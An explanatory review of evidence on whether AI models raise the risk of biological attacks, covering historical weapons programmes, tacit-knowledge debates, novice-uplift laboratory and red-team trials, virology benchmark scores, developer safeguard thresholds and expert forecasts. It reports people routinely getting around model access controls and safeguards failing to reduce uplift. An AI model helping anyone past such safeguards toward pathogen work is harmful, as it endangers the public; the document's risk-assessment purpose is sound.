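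The concern about maximum harm rests partly on a hypothesis that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing their hosts. A designer might be able to make a pathogen that does both. Sandbrink considered terrorism with such a pathogen improbable, because few people would want to use one and making it would take great skill even with AI. He also called many of the risks he described speculative.

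Design tools have since become more common and easier to use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it, which suggests that developers were not restricting the riskier tools more tightly. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers are adding chat interfaces so that people without training can operate the tools. They also describe the first AI-designed genome of a whole virus, though the virus infects bacteria, not people.

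### The five premises

The argument that AI could lead to a biological catastrophe has five premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass death.
2. A lack of knowledge and skill is one of the main things stopping them.
3. AI can supply enough of what they lack.
4. The remaining barriers, such as hands-on skill, materials, equipment and the risk of detection, would not stop them all.
5. A successful attack could be catastrophic.

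None of these premises concerns the AI system's own aims. An obedient system might even be more dangerous than one that sometimes refused requests. An AI system would only need to pass on to many people what a few specialists already know. It wouldn't need to be cleverer than human experts or invent a new disease.

### Who would want to

A few people have clearly wanted to carry out biological attacks. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an "unnerving track record" of attempts by terrorists, apocalyptic groups and individuals. It also quotes Jeff Alstott, a former US National Security Council official, who told the Senate in 2023 that classified records contained "fairly recent close-ish calls".

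Sceptics reply that the motive for such an attack is extremely rare. Most terrorists want attention for a cause more than they want to kill as many people as possible. A contagious disease could kill the people they claim to fight for, and simpler weapons are available. Righetti cites a count of only nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that no deliberate use of disease has had a major effect on a conflict.

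The difficulty of making the weapons may explain why so few people have tried, and more might try if AI improved their chances. Public records also miss plots that the police foil quietly or the plotters abandon. For one poison, those records suggest about one incident in the United States every three years, while some of the experts Righetti interviewed believed that more than ten people a year had such plans. An attacker working alone also has no one else to put to work.

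Outsiders can't determine how common the motive is because, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors and the technical problems they face is confidential. Public evidence shows that people with this motive exist, which is enough for the premise to be true, but the size of the risk depends on how many there are.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet programme

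Aum Shinrikyo is the usual evidence that skill is a barrier, because the cult had plenty of money and its biological weapons still failed. Righetti puts its spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million, adjusted for inflation. The scientist in charge of its biological work had a doctorate in virology, but Sandbrink reports a hypothesis that this scientist did not appreciate the difference between an organism and the poison it produces. The scientist also failed to turn a harmless strain into a dangerous one, although he had written instructions. After several failures the cult made nerve gas instead. Sandbrink thinks a modern AI assistant might have helped with both problems, but he acknowledges that the cult failed for other reasons too.

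The Soviet programme is a harder test for the argument. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes two weapons that scientists designed at one Russian institute and sent to factories elsewhere. The factories received samples and extensive instructions, but their staff could not make either weapon until the designers came to help. One factory, in Kazakhstan, needed five years. Even after the visiting scientists had supplied the missing knowledge, its staff spent three more years adapting the process to the site, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

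Both cases support the premise that a lack of skill stops people. But the Soviet case counts against the idea that better instructions would remove that barrier, because the factories had detailed instructions and trained staff.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, also found that management, the organisation of work and the social environment could advance or hold back a programme. She saw these effects in the large American and Soviet programmes and in those of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, and argued that secrecy makes the problems worse by stopping people from sharing what they know. An AI adviser would not obviously solve these problems. Sandbrink responds that future AI systems might let one person do the work of a large team, leaving fewer people to coordinate and fewer who could reveal the secret.

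The analogy with the Soviet factories is also imperfect, because they were meant to mass-produce a weapon, whereas an attacker who wanted to start an epidemic would rely on the disease to spread itself. Laboratory methods have become simpler since then, too. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that since the 1980s, experts have predicted after each new technology, including synthetic biology and gene editing, that biological weapons would become easy to make. The historical cases are good evidence that written instructions were not enough, but weaker evidence about what a person could do with modern equipment and an assistant that answers questions.

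### Tacit knowledge

The main objection to the premise that AI can supply what attackers lack is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI systems provide only explicit instructions, which users must adapt to their own equipment, supplies and even water. Novices don't know how to do this and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Some skills are unconscious, so people pass them on only by working side by side for a long time. Other knowledge belongs to a team as a whole and tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

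Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, is similarly cautious. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, she writes that the use of AI to develop biological weapons is a possibility that "remains distant". She adds that AI systems work with data that people can quantify or codify, and are no use for judging the tacit skills involved in weapons work. Her point is about using AI to detect weapons programmes, but the same limit would presumably apply to using AI to teach those skills.

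Sandbrink replies that AI could replace some kinds of tacit knowledge and not others. He expects an AI assistant to help little with muscle memory, such as a steady hand with laboratory instruments, unless robots take over the work. But scientists can put many undocumented adjustments into words, so an assistant could learn them and pass them on. He also thinks AI could supply "communal" knowledge, meaning knowledge that comes from combining several fields. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the same word for what a particular team learns by working together. An AI system trained on many fields might well combine facts from them, but it has no obvious way to learn a team's habits if the team never recorded them.

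Written tests cannot resolve this dispute, because they can cover only knowledge that somebody has put into words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, with some questions meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience. All the models tested scored higher than most of the specialists with doctorates, but lower than the experts' consensus answers. Righetti notes that good results on such tests suggest the information was less obscure than virologists had believed.

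The worry about mistaken answers is now weaker. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that people working in a garage "would often not know what they didn't know", and that their experiments might fail for weeks before they understood why. That is a serious problem for someone with only a manual, but an AI assistant can raise points the user never thought to ask about, and Righetti reports that AI systems can often diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. The user still has to make the correction by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, concluded that strong results on knowledge tests may overstate how much AI helps novices with physical experiments, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection would predict.

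### The 2024 critique of the evidence

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that it did not support the popular fears about AI models of the time. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author, later signed the letter on DNA screening. The team wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the increase in risk over what existing tools already allow. In an early study, students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but no group tried the same task with the internet alone. Three later studies, all involving the same consultancy, did include that comparison and found at most minor uplift.

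Peppin and colleagues also objected that this research covered only access to information. An attacker would still have to make the agent, test it and release it, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that linked better information to success at those stages. They called for studies of the whole chain. They also argued that training data for design tools were scarce and expensive and that the tools often performed poorly outside simulations, so only experts with good laboratories could exploit them.

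Their conclusion about information is now the weakest part of the critique. The studies they reviewed used models from early 2024 or before, and none with a published size had more than 100 participants, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models often helped novices match or outperform experts on biology tasks done at a computer. The AI-designed virus, although made by a skilled team, also makes it harder to dismiss design tools as too unreliable to matter.

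Peppin and colleagues' call to study every stage of an attack has held up better. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes large uplift in information but low and uncertain uplift across all the stages. Peppin and colleagues also allowed for progress, writing that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase biological risk, and regarded the harm as a future risk.

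### Materials, equipment and detection

Even an attacker with the right skills would face practical obstacles. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that turning a pathogen into a weapon requires processing it, keeping it stable and spreading it, and that a failure at any stage can ruin the effort. Contamination sometimes caused failures even in the American and Soviet programmes. Lone attackers also tend to give themselves away. In studies that Righetti cites, between 21 and 76 per cent revealed something about their plans, depending on what the researchers counted.

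Many of Righetti's interviewees nevertheless thought these obstacles much easier to overcome than the laboratory work. Much of the equipment is ordinary and sold openly. Officials discovered an illegal biological laboratory in Reedley, California, because of a breach of building rules. The interviewees disagreed about how hard it would be to release a pathogen. Some thought the first infections would be hard to cause, while others thought releasing a contagious pathogen would add little difficulty.

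*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models, responds to the objection that equipment and materials, rather than knowledge, are the main obstacle to biological attacks. It argues that automation, outsourcing and community laboratories may make equipment easier to obtain, and that knowledge can help people get around shortages. This argument is partly a prediction, and governments could counteract the trend with better checks on suppliers and customers.

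Several experts compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An attack succeeds only if it gets through every barrier. Removing one matters less if the others are strong, and removing two can increase the risk by much more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. Experts can easily agree that the remaining barriers would not stop every attacker, but they disagree more about what proportion would be stopped.

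### How bad an attack could be

Natural epidemics give a sense of how many people an infectious disease can kill. CNAS cites an estimate of nearly 29 million deaths from COVID-19. The 1918 influenza killed 1 to 2 per cent of humanity, which CNAS calculates would be 70 to 150 million people today. Both tolls are far above the million deaths that counted as catastrophic in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, but far below the 2022 tournament's threshold of over 800 million.

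These comparisons may exaggerate the danger, since people remember the natural diseases that spread and not those that died out. A pathogen made in a laboratory might infect hardly anyone. Righetti estimates that a release would have about a 20 per cent chance of killing more than 10,000 people.

The average harm also depends heavily on the rarest cases. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths for an epidemic that takes off. If epidemics that kill over 100 million people are excluded, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Someone who thinks a human-made epidemic could never kill that many people should therefore expect much less harm, even if they accept every other premise.

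### From capability to probability

Righetti's model quantifies the premises. It covers only individuals and groups of up to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. It multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the relevant education and enough money; the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory; the share of those people who would also overcome the practical obstacles; the share who would try in a given year; the chance that a release would kill more than 10,000 people; and the number of deaths if it did.

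In the AI scenario, AI raises science graduates' success rate in a three-month laboratory trial by 10 percentage points and helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts finds satisfactory. The table gives Righetti's central assumptions without AI and in this scenario. The last column is their product, including the 20 per cent chance of an epidemic.

| Group | People | Laboratory success | Practical success | Number per million who try each year | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
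|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 65% | 0.3 (unchanged) | 0.12% → 0.23% |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.03% → 0.69% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01% → 0.21% |
| Total | | | | | 0.16% → 1.13% |

Righetti's summary tables label the practical success rates as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but he uses them as success rates in his calculation. His published totals, 0.15 and 1.0 per cent a year, differ slightly from the simple products in the table because they come from simulations that vary all the quantities. Over 25 years, a constant yearly chance of 0.15 per cent would give about a 4 per cent chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.0 per cent would give about 22 per cent.

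Without AI, an estimated 52,000 science graduates could succeed (20 million people × 1 per cent × 26 per cent). If 0.03 in a million of them try each year, and each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by this group is about 0.03 per cent. In the AI scenario, laboratory success is 11 times as high and twice as many people try, so the risk from graduates is 22 times as large. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the total risk without AI but only a fifth with AI.

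Most of the increase comes from the assumed rise in laboratory success. That change alone, applied to all three groups, raises the total from 0.16 to 0.68 per cent. Doubling the number of graduates and others who try, with no change in skill, raises it only to 0.20 per cent. The two changes together raise it to 1.13 per cent, because every additional capable person also becomes more likely to try. Nearly half of the total increase therefore depends on Righetti's guess that twice as many people would try if attacks were easier.

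Help with planning has no separate effect on the result. Righetti left practical success unchanged because he assumed that AI's help would roughly offset the lower average ability of the additional people who reached that stage.

Success in the laboratory also depends partly on persistence. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. In the expert survey he drew on, most of the graduates' chance of succeeding without AI came from the few who would work for a year or more. To raise the graduates' success rate by 10 percentage points, an AI system would have to help people who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

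The number of people who want to attack affects the size of the two totals more than the ratio between them. If a tenth as many people in every group wanted to attack, both totals would fall by nine-tenths and the ratio would stay the same. Righetti estimates that between 0.003 and 0.3 science graduates in a million would try, a hundredfold range. His 90 per cent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without AI and 0.15 to 13 per cent with it, so the ranges overlap.

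Eleven reviewers, including Vogel, gave estimates, and the median rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The others had read a draft of Vogel's reasoning first, which may have moved their estimates towards his.

The conditional estimate of 1.0 per cent assumes that nobody adds safeguards in response. Righetti assumed the 10-point rise in laboratory success, and testing whether an AI system produces such a rise requires experiments with people in laboratories.

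## What experiments show about AI help with biology

Righetti's estimate depends heavily on how much AI improves people's chances of success in the laboratory, which researchers have tried to measure in several ways. Some give AI models written questions about virology. Others ask people to plan biological work on paper, or to carry out harmless laboratory tasks that need some of an attacker's skills. Written tests are quick and cheap but least like a real attack. Laboratory trials are more like one but still leave out obtaining materials, working in secret and releasing a pathogen.

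### Knowledge tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in April 2025. Its questions cover laboratory methods and failed experiments, and leave out openly hazardous material. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and respondents score only if they select all the true statements and no false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question right about once in 1,000.

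Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the experts on questions in their own specialities.

Newer models score more than twice the experts' average. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report published with that model, gives it a score of 58 per cent, compared with 59 for Mythos 5 and 55 for Opus 5. Claude Mythos Preview had reached 57 per cent in April 2026, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Small gaps between models mean little, because when Anthropic updated the way it runs the test, Mythos 5 gained three points and Opus 5 lost four. But the scores have clearly levelled off. Models may have stopped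 improving at this sort of problem, or the questions they still get wrong may be flawed or unusually hard.

METR points out that developers once used such tests to help rule out danger, because a model that knew less than biologists seemed unlikely to be much use to an attacker. The tests no longer provide that reassurance, but a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of another new model, describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

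### Novices working at a computer

A model's score on a test doesn't measure how well a person can use the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Some could use only the internet, while others also had several mid-2025 models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Access to the models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, an increase of about three and a half times. The researchers' figure of 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87, is a ratio of odds. On the virology test, novices scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, while experts scored 22 per cent. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10 per cent without AI and 41 per cent with it, while experts scored 31 per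 cent. In molecular biology, experts still did better than novices with AI, scoring about 33 per cent to the novices' 25.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself. The AI users' answers also often contained text written by a model, so their scores partly measure the models' ability rather than the novices' understanding. Copying a model's answers can raise a novice's test score but is little help with laboratory work.

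AI provided no benefit on one long virology task. The internet group scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given everyone the paper that described the method, and they suspect this removed most of the AI group's advantage, which would have come from finding the paper. The result is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But if the researchers are right, AI may help with such tasks mainly by finding the right document quickly.

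Participants with AI access used models with their normal safeguards, and about 90 per cent of them showed no sign of trouble with those safeguards. The safeguards of mid-2025 therefore did little to reduce the effect.

### Planning on paper

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a red-team study, an exercise in which people play the attackers. RAND randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and experts graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials with human participants, lists 15 teams and no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64 per cent of the time.

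The study had so few teams that it could have detected only a very large effect. The models were several generations older than today's, and they refused some of the participants' requests. The study is still a fair description of what chatbots added at the time, but it is poor evidence about any model released since. An Anthropic trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts, also in 2024, found no significant uplift either.

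Later planning trials have mostly found larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's 2025 trial. These trials were small, some with eight to ten participants, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

Anthropic's April 2026 trial graded plans for a virology task. According to *Section 2*, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent, carrying out a series of steps by itself. Plans that people wrote with Mythos Preview's help contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with the older Opus 4.6. One critical failure can ruin an attempt, so an average plan would probably not have worked as written. But a persistent person might find and correct the mistakes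 one at a time, which would take less time when there are fewer of them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested advanced models since November 2023 and published its findings in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that access to AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as access to the internet alone. The institute tested this in a real laboratory, which makes the finding stronger than one that depends only on graders' opinions. How alarming the increase is depends on the success rate with the internet alone, because a fivefold increase could be from 2 to 10 per cent or from 15 to 75 per cent, and the second would be far more alarming.

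AI may help trained people differently. Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. They judged the scenarios largely feasible, but the exercise had no control group, and the specialists had contributed their own knowledge. When Anthropic gave a similar task to scientifically trained fellows, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

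A defensive exercise tested whether AI can replace a specialist. Five teams, each with a biologist and someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams did slightly better on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the view in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that people with some training may benefit more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

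### The Active Site trial

Until 2025, laboratory trials were very small. One at Los Alamos National Laboratory had ten participants and found a trend in favour of AI, and one by Anthropic had eight and found no evidence of uplift. Active Site, a non-profit research organisation, then ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

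The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

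The participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Three of the trial's five tasks formed its core: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they model the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that succeeded.

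| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers chose before the trial began. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

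### What the null result can exclude

A trial can miss a real effect if few people succeed in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 per cent, the trial would still have missed the effect more than a quarter of the time.

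The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Combining the tasks makes better use of the data, but it assumes that AI's effect on one task is evidence about its effect on the others. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would.

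Progress within tasks also suggests a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and finished growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 per cent of AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons.

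The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. At the top of the interval for the core tasks, AI would have raised the success rate by 9 percentage points, from 6.6 to about 15.5 per cent. Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, had assumed a rise of 10 points in his scenario of AI-assisted attacks. The models of mid-2025 probably fell short of that, but the trial cannot show whether later models do too.

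It also measured only part of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, separated the work into tasks and simplified the DNA assembly. The virus was a type that Active Site considers simpler to build than influenza. Participants who completed every task would still have been far from making a weapon. However, an attacker could spend much longer than eight weeks, and people who reach later steps sooner may be more likely to finish eventually.

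AISI's internal studies seem more alarming. Transformer reports that the institute found beginners can complete difficult laboratory work when they can consult a language model. These successes are not by themselves evidence of uplift, because some of Active Site's novices succeeded with only the internet. AISI also found that models were significantly more helpful than biologists with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments, which more directly suggests that AI could replace some of the help a novice would otherwise need from a colleague.

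### AI-designed viruses

These trials tested language models. Among biological design tools, the clearest advance is the AI-generated virus genome. Bengio and colleagues had described one, for a virus that infects bacteria, in research from before December 2025. In August 2026, a Stanford team reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), published by the news site Axios, calls this the first use of the technology to create an organism not seen in nature, although the earlier genome may have been first.

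The results show that AI can propose a complete, working genome, which is harder than changing a single protein, but not that it can design a virus that would cause a pandemic. A virus that infects bacteria doesn't need to enter human cells, evade the immune system or spread from person to person, and success in a lab dish would not reveal how well a human virus did any of these. The teams were also skilled and well equipped, so their work is evidence about what specialists can do, not what novices can do.

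Scientists disagree more about how long these limits will last than about the limits themselves. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers at several universities warn that training models on data linking a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. The researchers also say developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building several layers of defence before the ability to make AI-enabled weapons becomes "undeniably advanced". She treats the new viruses as an early sign of danger even if no one has shown that the method works for human diseases.

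General-purpose models are also getting better at designing biological sequences. *Section 2* reports that in a challenge to design RNA sequences, Mythos Preview's average performance was better than that of three-quarters of a group of leading specialists in machine learning and biology, but it did not consistently match the top tenth. A high score for a design doesn't guarantee a working organism. Anthropic plans to retire one of its automated DNA-design tests partly because it doubts that high scores are a meaningful sign that the designs would function.

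### When developers added safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced stronger biological safeguards in 2025 without having shown that their models could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic did so in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to gentic.news, the company was uncertain whether the model had reached the relevant capability threshold. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* cites the company's evidence of uplift in planning as one reason for the decision. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI called the decision a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

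The companies had good reason to act once they could no longer rule out a serious risk, even if they thought it was small, because reliable filters take months to build and a mistake could do great harm. METR recommends that developers prepare safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. The company treats its recent models as having CB-1 abilities but says it is hard to be fully confident.

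Anthropic has judged that no model crosses the CB-2 threshold, but with less certainty than before. In June 2026 it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" for Mythos 5, and wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 still could not replace scarce experts because of weaknesses including poor strategic judgement, few new ideas and errors that only a skilled person would catch. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found that its plans were optimistic and that it mentioned practical obstacles only when challenged.

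The November 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.2 reached the same conclusion. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise based on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model, but no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed its conclusion.

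That complaint matters because Anthropic treats a model that may have crossed CB-1 as if it had, but can conclude that a model hasn't crossed CB-2 when the evidence is unclear. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement make that conclusion more likely. Anthropic has partly compensated by restricting access to advanced biological abilities in Mythos 5 and 5.1 anyway. A company's safeguards may therefore show how concerned it is better than its formal verdict does.

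Evidence from actual use is limited. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases since December in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent to study them, which can have legitimate aims. Bettelheim and Owens quote the company's conclusion that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. The company saw them as a sign that researchers linked to hostile states routinely get around its access controls. Trials with untrained students reveal little about what such researchers could gain from AI.

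### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

The models failed to help novices in the lab partly because they gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks of Active Site's participants, focusing on the DNA task. Participants had to decide which pieces to combine, and how, before doing any laboratory work, which is a problem one would expect a language model to handle well.

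Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 AI users whose plans could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) completed the task. The original analysis had found that 56 of the 77 AI users requested the correct materials. The 12 who succeeded were only 21 per cent of that group, so it appeared that most had failed at the practical stage. But many of the 56 had also requested the wrong pieces of DNA and then used those.

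This weakens the case that hands-on skill was the main barrier. If all 60 people who requested materials had received a correct plan, and the same 41 per cent had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly written questions better, so the researchers expect future trials could show more uplift. Their analysis makes that plausible, but only a new trial with people in a laboratory could confirm it.

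Test questions are also easier for a model to answer than a novice's own questions, because experts write them in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice may not know which facts matter. Forty per cent of the AI users in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image for the models. Practice in using AI might help, but the people who used the models most were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

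Some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. These findings fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that written advice is a poor substitute for practical experience. However, more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

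A laboratory project also requires success at every stage, whereas a test gives credit for each answer separately. If a person had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of three independent stages, the chance of completing all three would be about 22 per cent. Raising each chance to 70 per cent would raise the total to about 34 per cent. But if AI helped with only two stages and the third stayed at 5 per cent, the total could not exceed 5 per cent. A model can therefore get much better at answering most biology questions and still add little to the chance of completing a project until it also helps with the hardest stage.

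Automation could change which stage is hardest. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into molecular biology experiments and operate the instruments. Such systems could reduce the practical skill users need. People still have to build the laboratory, prepare its materials and deal with some breakdowns. The published demonstrations did not involve living cells, and Turner notes that they don't establish that a novice could do dangerous work.

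Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia have received a grant to study how closely test scores track real laboratory abilities (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*). METR would like to see a large trial about every six months. But the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

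## What biosecurity experts forecast and where they disagree

Laboratory trials measure only part of what determines the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, so estimates of the overall risk still depend on judgement. Specialists in biology and biosecurity ought to be the best judges. Most of those who have given forecasts or interviews think AI raises the risk, but they disagree widely about how much.

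### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of such forecasts. Between December 2024 and February 2025, it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The researchers also asked how the forecast would change in each of thirteen scenarios in which language models had reached some stated ability by early 2026.

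Of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 per cent had doctorates. The institute found them through leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may be more worried about AI than most biologists are.

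The table gives the median expert's answers, and converts each into a five-year figure.

| What the experts assumed | Chance in 2028 | Chance over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular about AI (baseline) | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a written test | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% | 6.1% |
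| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% | 2.0% |

If the chance of an epidemic is 1.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in five years is about 7.3 per cent (1 − 0.985^5). This assumes that the risk stays the same each year, but the experts forecast only one year.

Under the safeguards in the last row, developers of the most advanced models would keep the weights private and block attempts to get around the models' refusals, and major economies would require DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The median expert thought these measures together would undo nearly nine-tenths of the increase.

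The institute reports that the superforecasters' results were similar. But Williams found that biological-risk experts in the 2022 tournament had mostly given higher estimates than superforecasters.

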